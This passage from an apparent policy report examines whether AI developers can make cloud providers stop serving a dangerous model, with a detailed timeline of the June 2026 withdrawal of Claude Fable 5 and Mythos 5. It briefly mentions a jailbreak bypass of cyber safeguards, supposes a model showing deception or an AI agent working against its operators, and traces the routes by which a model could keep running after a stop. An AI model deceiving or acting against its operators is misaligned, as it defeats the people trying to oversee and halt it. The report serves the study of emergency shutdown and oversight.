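| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models | Main terms announced | Runs through 2032; no recall right announced |
| Amazon's agreements with OpenAI | Size announced | Unknown |

### Buying chips and licensing a model

*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion on Google's cloud, $110.0 billion on Amazon's and $44.9 billion on Microsoft's. The Google and Microsoft agreements run until 2033 and the Amazon one until 2036. Under the Google and Amazon agreements, Anthropic must pay the difference if it spends less than the minimum. According to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic can leave any of the three agreements only if the supplier seriously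 breaches the contract and does not fix the breach. It can also cancel parts of the Microsoft deal for capacity that Microsoft never delivers.

These terms govern Anthropic as a customer that rents machines, and "non-cancelable" means that Anthropic can't stop paying for them. They don't establish whether Anthropic can make AWS stop selling Claude on Bedrock, where Anthropic is the supplier. The distribution contract could be easier or harder to end than the purchase contract.

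The two could still affect each other. Suppose AWS ignored an urgent request to remove Fable 5.1 from Bedrock. If the purchase agreement included the duty to remove it, or if a breach of one agreement counted as a breach of the other, Anthropic might gain the right to cancel a $110 billion commitment, which would be a serious threat to AWS. If the agreements are separate, AWS could break its promise about the model without losing any of the money Anthropic owes for machines. The public descriptions don't show which is the case.

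Anthropic's accounts give a little indirect evidence about who has rights over the service. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud marketplace, Anthropic records the whole price as revenue and treats the cloud's share as a marketing cost. It justifies this by saying it is the "principal" in the sale, because it sets the price and delivers the service, according to 金融界's *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌* (2026), a Chinese financial site's account of a confidential draft of the filing. OpenAI has told investors and staff that this accounting inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars.

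Under US accounting rules, a principal must control a service before the customer receives it. A company can meet this test through its pricing power and its responsibility to the customer, even if another company runs the machines. The accounting for Claude on Bedrock makes it somewhat more likely that Anthropic kept substantial contractual rights over its model, but it doesn't show that Anthropic controls the machines running it, and it is no evidence of a deadline for removal.

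In its draft S-1, Anthropic also warns investors that relying on a few partners could create conflicts of interest and harm its access to computing power. It says the cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms, which might influence how they allocate chips and how hard they promote Claude. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warns in the filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". If Anthropic takes both warnings seriously, it has reason to want a removal clause that works even when relations with a cloud company are bad.

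### Could OpenAI recall a model from Microsoft?

OpenAI's position with Microsoft is different because Microsoft has a licence to use OpenAI's models through 2032. Microsoft's exclusive right to distribute the models ended on April 27, 2026, which freed OpenAI to sell them through other clouds but did not take them away from Microsoft.

A company that grants a licence for a fixed term usually can't end it early unless the contract allows cancellation or the other party commits a serious breach. For example, a publisher that sells a film studio the rights to a novel until 2032 can't cancel in 2027 just because it has changed its mind. By the same reasoning, OpenAI probably can't make Microsoft stop running GPT-6 Astra just by deciding that the model is unsafe. If their contract has no recall clause, Microsoft could refuse without breaching it.

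A recall clause may well exist. It could let OpenAI withdraw one faulty version while Microsoft kept its rights to the rest. When the companies restructured their relationship in October 2025, they announced that Microsoft's rights would also cover models built after artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work), "with appropriate safety guardrails". Those guardrails might include a duty to withdraw a dangerous model, but the announcement didn't define them or name who decides what is appropriate.

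OpenAI has some leverage without a recall clause. It could decline to help Microsoft fix faults in the old model, or quickly offer a safer replacement to give Microsoft less reason to keep the old one. Microsoft would also run a large legal and reputational risk if it kept selling a model that its maker had publicly called dangerous. A contract would matter most if the companies honestly disagreed about the danger. For example, OpenAI's researchers might find evidence of deception in tests that Microsoft's staff couldn't reproduce, while thousands of Azure customers depended on the model. It isn't clear from the public terms which company would prevail.

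The end of exclusivity also made it harder for OpenAI to stop a model completely. It had to persuade one hyperscaler before April 27 and now has to persuade at least two, each of which can point out that the other is still serving the model.

Less is public about Amazon. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $248 billion of contracts between Amazon and the two developers. Anthropic accounts for $110 billion of that, which leaves about $138 billion for OpenAI. This fits the $38 billion agreement that OpenAI and AWS announced in 2025 and its $100 billion expansion in 2026. These contracts are purchases of computing power. OpenAI has no public filing like Anthropic's S-1, and AIStockWire found no disclosed cancellation terms for most of OpenAI's contracts. The companies have published nothing on the separate question of whether OpenAI can have a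 model removed from Bedrock.

### What customers have agreed to

A cloud provider that stops a model overnight may anger its customers, so it will check what it has promised them. If its contracts allow a sudden stop, it has one less reason to refuse the developer's request.

Someone who uses Claude on Bedrock has accepted terms from both Amazon and Anthropic. Under the *Anthropic on Bedrock* terms of September 2024, Anthropic contracted directly with each customer (Anthropic, 2024). Customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom contracted with an Irish subsidiary, and all others with the US company. The draft S-1 also describes Anthropic as contracting directly with marketplace customers, while the cloud providers collect the payments.

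This means Anthropic could tell customers, without going through AWS, that they no longer have legal permission to use a model. But the notice wouldn't shut the model off. AWS's servers would keep running it for anyone who ignored the notice, as an attacker would. Anthropic says that more than 100,000 customers run Claude on Bedrock, and it couldn't check that all of them had complied.

OpenAI may have no right of its own to suspend service to customers who use its models through AWS or Microsoft. AWS sells OpenAI's models outside Marketplace and Microsoft treats them as its own product, so the customer's main contract is probably with the cloud provider. OpenAI would then have to rely on the provider's right to suspend service.

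Providers have fairly broad rights to cut off access. In their general terms as of 2025, AWS, Google and Microsoft each promised roughly 12 months' notice before removing an important function, with exceptions for security and legal requirements. AWS also made an exception for intellectual-property problems, which would help it remove a model sooner if the developer had ended the licence. Anthropic's and OpenAI's own commercial terms at the time also allowed them to suspend access for security reasons or where the law required it.

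How clearly the security exception applies depends on the emergency. If Fable had begun to sabotage customers' software, a cloud could easily call the stop a security measure. The exception applies less clearly if the model works perfectly for paying customers but might help a stranger design a biological weapon, because the danger is to the public rather than to the cloud or the customer. A cautious lawyer might then want a government order, or at least a written request from the developer, before relying on the exception. A developer's request can therefore be useful to a cloud even where it has no legal force.

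Many of Anthropic's customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). A customer that loses a model without warning may have little claim to compensation, but it can switch to another supplier the same day.

### One model, three end dates

The clouds follow their own timetables for ordinary retirements. On schedules published in late 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 was due to be retired from Anthropic's own API in February 2026, from Bedrock in April and from Google's platform in May. Customers could therefore keep using the same weights through Google for nearly three months after Anthropic stopped serving them itself.

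Different notice periods explain much of the gap. Anthropic promised customers of its own API at least 60 days' notice at the time, while AWS's "legacy" period lasts at least six months. If both companies announce a retirement on the same day and give only the minimum notice, the model will stay available on Bedrock about four months longer than on Anthropic's API.

None of this was an emergency, and Anthropic may have been happy for the clouds to take longer, since customers paid throughout, so the dates are weak evidence that a cloud would resist an urgent stop. They do show that ending a model on Anthropic's API doesn't end it elsewhere, and that the clouds had a contractual right to continue for some months, or at least Anthropic's consent. A developer planning for emergencies would want a clause that overrides the ordinary timetable. Otherwise, a cloud could answer an urgent request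 by citing the six months it has promised its customers.

### What a court could do, and how fast

If the contract does require AWS to remove a model within two hours and AWS doesn't, Anthropic would have a claim for breach, and a court could award damages or order AWS to remove it.

Damages are a poor remedy for this kind of harm. They compensate the injured party for its own loss, and Anthropic might struggle to prove one. AWS would keep collecting customer fees during the delay and would owe Anthropic most of the money, so Anthropic's revenue would be higher than if AWS had obeyed. The people at risk from a dangerous model are mostly not parties to the contract. Anthropic could cite damage to its reputation or lawsuits from victims, but these losses are hard to quantify, and large commercial contracts usually cap what one side can recover from the other.

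The parties could agree in advance on a sum the cloud provider would owe for delay, such as a fixed payment per hour. Courts generally enforce such clauses if the sum is a reasonable estimate of the loss and not a punishment. Such a clause would give the provider a reason to act quickly, though a hyperscaler could afford almost any sum that a court would accept as reasonable.

An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, is closer to what the developer wants. In a US federal court, the quickest form is a temporary restraining order. A judge can grant one without hearing the other side if the applicant shows it will suffer immediate and irreparable harm. The order lasts up to 14 days unless the court extends it. A preliminary injunction lasts longer but requires a hearing. The judge considers whether the applicant is likely to win, whether it faces irreparable harm, how the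 order would affect both sides and whether it serves the public interest. The applicant normally also has to put up money in case the order turns out to be wrong.

With a strong case, Anthropic might be able to force AWS to remove a model in about three and a half days. Suppose Anthropic asks AWS at noon on Friday to stop the model, and AWS refuses that evening. Anthropic's lawyers file on Saturday with sworn statements from its researchers. A judge hears both sides on Monday morning and grants the order that afternoon, and AWS removes the model that night. This timeline assumes a clear contract, good evidence and a judge willing to decide a technical dispute quickly. With an ambiguous contract, it could take weeks. An arbitration clause could add further delay, although many arbitration bodies have emergency procedures.

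Three and a half days would be fast for a lawsuit but slow for an emergency stop, because an AI agent with access to a company's systems can do a great deal of damage over a weekend. The developer would also have to explain the flaw to the court. It could ask to file the details under seal, but more people would still learn how to misuse a model that was running.

If the developer ended the licence first, a cloud that kept running the model might also be infringing copyright or misusing a trade secret. It is unsettled whether copyright protects weights, because a training process, not a person, produces the numbers. Trade-secret law fits better because the weights are valuable and the developer keeps them confidential. But these claims go through the same courts and take just as long.

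Courts are more useful for the slower stages. If AWS had stopped serving a model but refused to delete the weights, Anthropic could ask a court to order AWS to delete them and to swear that it had done so. A delay of several weeks would matter much less at this stage, provided AWS wasn't using the copy. Such an order could also give Anthropic some of the verification that its contract may lack, because lying to a court has much worse consequences for a company than a commercial dispute.

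A removal clause is probably valuable mainly because it helps the cloud provider act quickly before any dispute, rather than because the developer could threaten to sue. An engineer on call at 3 a.m. is more likely to disable a model if a written procedure requires it than if the engineer has to wake a vice president and ask. The cloud's lawyers can also approve the stop faster when they have already agreed to the terms. These benefits depend on the people on duty knowing about the clause.

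### Money as pressure on both sides

Developers and cloud providers can also hurt each other financially. That pressure could work faster than a court, or it could discourage a developer from asking a provider to stop selling a model.

Anthropic depends on the clouds for customers as well as chips. Sales through Amazon and Google accounted for 47% of its revenue in 2025. Cloud marketplaces accounted for 48% in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). McEachran's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) gives the same share for January to September. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.96 billion, or about $184 million a day. If 48% of that came through the clouds, withdrawing every Claude model from them would have cost Anthropic about $88 million a day in revenue.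 Withdrawing a single model would cost less, because many customers would move to another Claude model.

Anthropic would still have to pay its bills during a stop. Sean calculates that its minimum payments to the three clouds average roughly $34 billion a year, though it could use some of the idle machines to train new models or serve older ones. It also held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. Even with that loss, Anthropic could afford a painful stop of a few days, but a stop of several months would be much more serious.

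Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion more through December 2030, partly on condition that Anthropic's revenue over the previous 12 months meets certain targets. Zinner notes that Google can defer this money if Anthropic misses them. If Anthropic withdrew its models for a long time, it could therefore both lose revenue and have its funding delayed. This risk looks small for now, since Anthropic says it has historically exceeded the targets and it had drawn none of the money by the end of June.

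Amazon's leverage over Anthropic is financial. It collects payments from Bedrock customers and passes Anthropic its share. At the end of 2025, third parties such as Amazon and Google were responsible for collecting 60% of the $909 million that customers owed, and Anthropic has warned that a dispute could hurt its cash flow. Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older loans to Anthropic. When these fall due, Amazon may choose to recover the money by paying Anthropic less under certain commercial agreements. Given Anthropic's current reserves, neither the payment collection nor the loans are likely to decide whether it asks for a stop.

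Anthropic's partners Amazon and Google couldn't use their shares to replace its board if the directors withdrew a profitable model for safety reasons. According to the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its strategic business partners mainly hold non-voting shares, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can appoint a majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which requires its directors to weigh the company's public purpose against shareholders' profits.

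Amazon would have a lot to lose from a serious quarrel with Anthropic. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Amazon valued its stake in Anthropic at $238.7 billion, more than twice what Anthropic has committed to spend with Amazon. By comparison, Amazon and Google received only about $351 million in distribution fees in 2025, or 16% of sales. At that rate, sales of $88 million a day would earn the cloud providers a combined $14 million or so a day. If ignoring a safety request reduced the value of Amazon's stake by 1%, Amazon would lose about $2.4 billion, more than five months of those combined fees.

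The stake could also make Amazon reluctant to support a withdrawal, which might lower Anthropic's value. Amazon might press Anthropic to fix the model quietly or to wait until after an important announcement. Once Anthropic had made its decision public, though, Amazon's interest as an investor would mostly favor cooperation, because a public fight over safety would hurt Anthropic more than a short interruption in sales would.

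Anthropic has much less leverage over Amazon and Google than its spending suggests. It has committed to spend at least $231.3 billion with the two companies combined, and it can't withhold that money from a cloud that refuses to remove a model unless the refusal counts as a serious breach of the purchase agreement. It can only threaten to withhold spending above the minimum and future contracts. Its agreements with SpaceXAI, which also supplies it with chips, are easier to leave because either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. Of the three clouds, Microsoft has the smallest spending commitment from Anthropic, but Anthropic runs the model itself there and needs no leverage to stop it.

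## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026. That Friday evening it received a US government order and withdrew both models everywhere at short notice, including from Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms. The contract terms on removing a model are private, and this withdrawal is the best public evidence of how quickly several clouds can stop serving the same model. Nobody planned it as a test of an emergency stop, and in some respects it was an easy one.

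### Amazon's report and the government's order

Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Amazon called administration officials about it on the evening of Thursday, June 11, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, and at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Nolan (2026), in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's*, cites press reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter personally. It isn't clear whether Amazon tested the model on its own initiative, because an unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback.

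AWS operates Bedrock, so Amazon could have stopped serving Fable 5 there on its own on Thursday night. There is no public sign that it did. Its contract with Anthropic may not have allowed it, or Amazon may have thought that stopping one platform would achieve little while customers could still buy the model elsewhere.

Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A person at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes, citing a national security threat but no details. Both models were still running when the deadline passed. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, later wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. According to Nolan, Amodei maintained that the bypass was narrow.

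The order, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., was an export control, a rule that restricts which foreigners may receive a technology. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. The US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

Anthropic complied but objected, arguing in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it later tested, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had read the report at Anthropic's request,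 told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained.

Anthropic believed the model it was withdrawing was safe, so it had less reason to hurry than if its own researchers had found something alarming. It may be able to withdraw a model faster than it did that evening.

### Why a ban on foreigners stopped everyone

The order required Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. It didn't bar Americans from using the models, but it took effect immediately. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

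Blocking requests from abroad would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners living in the United States. An API key also does not identify the person using it, since a company may share one key among hundreds of employees or build it into a product that anyone can use. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that a foreign employee might even use a restricted model unknowingly, through a sales platform or coding tool that sends requests to the model automatically.

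Anthropic had even less information on Bedrock, because requests there use AWS credentials and AWS doesn't give model developers access to the accounts where it runs their models. The only quick way to comply was to ask AWS to stop serving the model altogether.

AWS's cooperation is weaker evidence that clouds do what developers ask than it may seem. The order restricted foreigners, and AWS cut off its American customers too because Anthropic requested it. But AWS also couldn't sort its users by nationality, so keeping the model running for Americans would have risked supplying it to foreigners against a national security order, whatever AWS's own legal duties under that order were. Its lawyers would probably have recommended a complete stop even if Anthropic had asked for less.

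### The night of June 12

The times below are in UTC, which in June is four hours ahead of Washington and seven ahead of San Francisco. Anthropic received the order at 21:21 on June 12.

Anthropic announced the suspension on its status page at 00:50 on June 13, 3 hours and 29 minutes later, according to a copy of the notice in IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). At 01:01, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison could still use Fable 5 in Claude.ai and in the coding tool Claude Code. His *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) includes the log of a script that sent the word "hi" to Anthropic's API about once a minute to find out when the model would stop. The 36th request succeeded at 01:57:59, and the 37th failed at 01:59:00 with a message that Fable 5 was not available and a suggestion to use Opus 4.8.

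Anthropic therefore cut off Willison's API access 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order. This is the only precise public measurement of a cut-off on any platform that night. It covers one account, and Anthropic may have cut off other customers a little earlier or later. The time is consistent with Axios's report that users had lost access by about 02:00.

At 01:26, 4 hours and 5 minutes after the order, AWS announced that Anthropic "has asked us to revoke access" to both models for all users in all regions, according to *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026), an incident record by the status-page tracker Pingoru. Anthropic's own API still answered Willison for another half an hour, so Anthropic had evidently contacted AWS before finishing its own shutdown, which was sensible because cloud providers need time to revoke access.

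The notice doesn't establish that Bedrock had stopped serving the models by 01:26. The first sign that it had stopped comes from APIYI, a reseller that bought access to Fable 5 through Bedrock. According to APIYI's *claude-fable-5 supply paused* (2026), the company told its customers at 02:25 that AWS had paused the model and showed them the error Bedrock was returning.

Even this error is weak evidence, because Bedrock had been failing on Fable 5 before the order. APIYI's *claude-fable-5 · AWS Bedrock 503 after 9 PM tonight* (2026) reports that calls began to fail at 13:00 on June 11, more than a day earlier, and that Amazon staff had confirmed a fault on AWS's side. On both days, the software stopped after its maximum number of attempts. A customer who saw only that part of the error couldn't have known whether the new model was overloaded or withdrawn, whereas Anthropic's error message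 made the cause clear.

At 18:13 on June 15, almost three days after the order, AWS confirmed that both models remained unavailable for all users in all regions (Pingoru, 2026). Bedrock had probably stopped serving them much sooner, but no precise time is public.

### Google's platform and Microsoft Foundry

Neither Google nor Microsoft appears to have published a time for the withdrawal. Google Cloud recorded Fable 5's arrival in its release notes on June 9 but apparently added no entry for its emergency withdrawal. The notes cover ordinary retirements in detail. On July 8, for example, Google gave customers 43 days' warning that xAI's Grok 4.1 models would shut down, and specified the error that requests would then return, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* (2026).

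Fable 5 did become unavailable on Google's platform, however. When Claude Sonnet 5 launched there at the end of June, a post on Google Cloud's developer forum said Fable 5 would "be returning soon". On June 30, Anthropic promised to "re-enable access on AWS, Google Cloud, and Microsoft Foundry", so Fable 5 had been unavailable on all three.

This promise is the main evidence for Foundry. Microsoft's launch post for Fable 5 has no note about the suspension. But Anthropic operated the model on Foundry and may have stopped it there with the same change that stopped its own API. The missing stop time for Google matters more, because Google may have had to receive, accept and carry out a request.

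### How the stop reached other products

Several downstream services also lost Fable 5. In a note dated June 12, added to its launch announcement, GitHub (2026) said it had suspended the model throughout Copilot. The note doesn't include a time, but if GitHub used the local date at its San Francisco headquarters, it announced the suspension before 07:00 UTC on June 13.

Notion, a note-taking and document service, announced at 03:04 that it had disabled Fable 5, according to Pingoru's *In compliance with Anthropic and US policy, we have disabled Fable 5* (2026). Customers' custom agents that had been using it switched to Opus 4.8. In *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway*, the web-hosting company Vercel told its AI gateway customers that it didn't know "if or when" the model would return. That notice doesn't give a time of day either.

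Two other companies wrote about the withdrawal only after their users had seen errors, and may have learned of it from those errors. Netlify, another web-hosting company, reported at 08:25 that requests to Fable 5 through its gateway were failing, according to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026). At GitLab, which runs a software development platform, every user who chose Fable 5 in the chat assistant got an error message. The errors set off internal alerts, and engineers then removed the model from GitLab's services, according to GitLab's *2026-06-13* (2026).

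GitLab's users had already lost access to the model when GitLab removed it, so the removal only kept them from choosing a menu option that no longer worked. For the same reason, Netlify's 11-hour gap after the order doesn't show that anyone could still use the model through Netlify during that time.

A gateway with accounts at both Anthropic and AWS might have kept access to Fable 5 a little longer. If Bedrock stopped serving the model at 02:25, for instance, the gateway could have offered it for 26 minutes after Anthropic's API stopped. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check for such remaining routes, including alternative model names, fallback rules and suppliers that might still pass requests to the suspended models through "secondary platforms".

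### How long the stop took

| Time (UTC) | Time since the order | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 12, 21:21 | 0 | The order reaches Anthropic | Anthropic's statement |
| June 13, 00:50 | 3 h 29 min | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension | Notice |
| June 13, 01:01 | 3 h 40 min | Fable 5 still works in Claude.ai and Claude Code | User's observation |
| June 13, 01:26 | 4 h 05 min | AWS announces Anthropic's request | Notice |
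| June 13, 01:59 | 4 h 38 min | Anthropic's API refuses a request | Measured cut-off |
| June 13, 02:25 | 5 h 04 min | A reseller reports failed calls to Bedrock | User's observation, cause uncertain |
| June 13, 03:04 | 5 h 43 min | Notion announces that it has disabled Fable 5 | Notice |
| June 13, 08:25 | 11 h 04 min | Netlify reports failing requests | Notice |
| June 15, 18:13 | 68 h 52 min | AWS confirms that both models are unavailable in all regions | Notice |
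| Unknown | Unknown | Google's platform and Foundry stop serving the models | No time published |

The slowest platform sets the stop time. On each platform *i*, the delay after the developer's decision has three parts:

- *nᵢ*, the notice time, until the developer's request reaches the people who run the platform;
- *dᵢ*, the decision time, until they agree to act;
- *rᵢ*, the rollout time, until their systems refuse requests everywhere.

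In these terms:

stop time = max over all platforms of (*nᵢ* + *dᵢ* + *rᵢ*).

On developer-operated hosting, *n* and *d* are close to zero.

The times in the table are measured from the order, so they include Anthropic's own delay, *a*. In that time its staff had to read the letter, work out that a partial ban was impossible and decide on a complete stop. They may also have spent some of that time arguing. Axios reports that Amodei and other Anthropic officials talked with the administration after learning that it would impose the export rules.

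Anthropic must have decided by 00:50, when it announced the suspension, so *a* was at most 3 hours and 29 minutes. Its own API took about 1 hour and 9 minutes to stop if Anthropic decided just before the announcement, or 4 hours and 38 minutes if it decided the moment the letter arrived.

The figure for AWS is harder to interpret because the public timeline doesn't establish when Anthropic contacted AWS. If it was at 00:40, AWS posted its notice 46 minutes later, on a Friday evening, which is quick. If it was at 22:00, which also fits the timeline, the notice took 3 hours and 26 minutes. A developer would expect very different response times from AWS in the next emergency depending on which is correct.

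| Platform | Notice (*n*) | Decision (*d*) | Rollout (*r*) | Total since the order, including *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own API | None needed | None needed | Between 1 h 09 min and 4 h 38 min | 4 h 38 min |
| Amazon Bedrock | At most 4 h 05 min, including *a* | Unknown | Unknown | Perhaps 5 h 04 min or less; certainly no more than 68 h 52 min |
| Google's platform | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Less than about 18 days |
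| Microsoft Foundry | Probably none needed | Probably none needed | Unknown | Less than about 18 days |

The stop wasn't complete until the slowest platform had turned the models off, so it took at least 4 hours and 38 minutes from the order. It took no more than about 18 days, because Anthropic's June 30 promise to restore access confirmed that the models were off on every cloud. The true figure is almost certainly a matter of hours. The order was international news, and many people wanted to keep using Fable 5, so a platform that still offered it the next day would probably have attracted attention. But this inference relies on a lack of reports, and the platform with the least public information may well have been the slowest.

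Anthropic could have measured all of this by running a script like Willison's on every platform, and perhaps it did. A good test would record the wording of each error because of Bedrock's earlier faults. It would also keep running for some hours after the first refusal, in case a region or a queue of jobs was still active. Willison's log covers only new requests, so it doesn't show whether long jobs that customers had started before 01:59 ran to the end.

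Anthropic announced the suspension 69 minutes before its API refused Willison, so anyone who read the status page knew the model would soon be unavailable but could still use it. This did little harm when the aim was to comply with an order about nationality. If attackers had already been exploiting a model, or an AI agent had been working against its operators, the announcement would have given them more than an hour's warning. A developer in that position would want to cut off access first and explain afterwards.

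### The return

Anthropic spent the following two weeks working with the government and Amazon on the reported bypass. It trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked a larger number of harmless coding requests. Mythos 5 came back first, for a set of US organizations that the government approved on June 26. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic promised to restore Fable 5 on its own services on July 1 and on the cloud platforms "as quickly as possible".

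Fable 5 returned to at least one cloud with almost no extra delay. An engineer at the Japanese company Classmethod got an answer from it on Bedrock at 06:50 UTC on July 1, according to the company's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). That was 11:50 p.m. on June 30 in San Francisco, where Anthropic has its headquarters. Bedrock access may therefore have returned before Anthropic's own service, whose exact return time isn't public.

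But the model didn't work through every Bedrock route. Classmethod's successful call used the identifier for US routing. The global identifier produced server errors in Virginia and an error about data-retention settings in Tokyo. The newer endpoint, `bedrock-mantle`, returned a message that the model did not exist in all five regions tested. A tester who had tried only that endpoint would have concluded that Fable 5 was still off. During a stop, a developer who checked one route and saw a refusal could wrongly assume that the others had closed too.

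The Bedrock regions serving Fable 5 had also changed. Channy (2026) wrote on AWS's blog that they were Northern Virginia and Stockholm at launch. On July 1, Classmethod found the model active in Virginia, Ohio, Oregon, Ireland and Tokyo, and Stockholm was no longer on the list, so a checklist of regions from June 12 would have been out of date by then.

| Service | When Fable 5 returned |
|---|---|
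| Anthropic's own services | July 1 |
| Amazon Bedrock | By 06:50 UTC on July 1 through US routing; later or unknown for other routes |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Date unknown; Amazon confirmed the return in an undated post |
| Google's platform | Date unknown; the release notes for July and August do not mention it |
| Microsoft Foundry | Date unknown |
| Notion | Incident closed at 22:08 UTC on July 1 |
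| GitHub Copilot | By July 16, when users had trouble with the model |

Amazon's post covers both of its Claude products. On July 1, Anthropic wrote in an update that it had restored access to both models, but it did not list the platforms.

Some websites gave the wrong date for the return. Netlify closed its incident on June 15 while the model was still off everywhere. IsDown's *AI Gateway Claude Fable 5 unavailable* (2026) then described the event as a 49-hour outage that ended "when access was restored". AWS closed its incident at about the same time, but said in its final message that the models remained unavailable. TheNote's *Claude Fable 5 Global Access Restored* put the end of the controls on July 4 and the return on July 5, several days too late. On a status page, "resolved" may mean only that the company has finished posting updates, so neither a developer nor a regulator should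 use it to judge whether a platform is serving a model.

### How hard a test it was

No partner is known to have refused or argued. The cloud platforms apparently carried out the withdrawal within one night, although it began late on a Friday, when many of the people who had to approve it would have been leaving work, and it inconvenienced many customers. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a commercial model deployed to "hundreds of millions of people". Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the United Kingdom had been using it, according to Nolan.

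The cloud providers had strong reasons to cooperate, though. Any that kept serving the models would have defied the US government, one of their customers, on a matter of national security. Amazon had the least reason to resist, since its researchers had found the bypass and its executives had taken it to the White House. If Anthropic had asked for the same stop without a government order, AWS might have wanted to see the evidence first. The decision time *d* would then have been much longer, but the June events don't show how much longer.

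The model was also easy to give up. Customers had had it for only three days, so few could have rebuilt important software around it. Opus 4.8 remained available as a substitute, and AWS assured customers that they could keep using it "in full confidence". AWS served Fable 5 on Bedrock from only two regions and had sold no reserved capacity for it. A model that had been on sale for a year might run in dozens of regions under long contracts.

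Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common severity scale for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. The proposed scale would rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to what an attacker can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to start on preliminary countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. If a cloud's security staff had already accepted the scale, they would have less to debate in a future case. But the proposal deals with countermeasures in general and sets no deadline for a cloud to stop serving a model.

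The episode may also have made some customers want models that are harder to stop. Nolan reports that Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. A European government that took this warning seriously would look for a supplier whose models it could run on its own machines, beyond the reach of both Washington and the developer. If a closed-weight developer agreed to this to keep the customer, it would have one more host to reach when it needed to stop its models in an emergency.

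There is no evidence that anyone deleted the weights. The order only required Anthropic to suspend access, and Anthropic announced on the first night that it was working to restore it, so neither Anthropic nor AWS had a reason to destroy copies they hoped to use again soon. At least one copy survived, because Mythos 5 was running for approved organizations by the end of June. AWS probably kept its copy too, since Bedrock was answering requests within about a day of the government lifting the controls, although Anthropic could have delivered a new copy in that time. During the 18 days that the controls were in force, AWS's engineers could probably have restarted Fable 5 whenever they chose, and Anthropic would have had to trust them not to.

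## The Pentagon dispute and other cases of clouds deciding for themselves

In March 2026, three months before the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Amazon, Google and Microsoft were under pressure to stop selling Claude, though Anthropic wanted them to continue. The US defense secretary had told every company that does business with the military to cut its commercial ties with Anthropic. All three kept selling Claude to customers outside defense work. Anthropic sued the government, and the lawsuits produced sworn testimony on whether the company could switch off the copies of Claude that the military uses.

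### The order to cut ties with Anthropic

The Department of War, as the administration calls the Department of Defense, has used Claude Gov, a national security version of Claude, since March 2025. It gets the model through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. In the fall of 2025, the Department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

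Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He warned that the Department might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. A developer that wanted to withdraw a model from the military for safety reasons might therefore face a legal order to keep supplying it.

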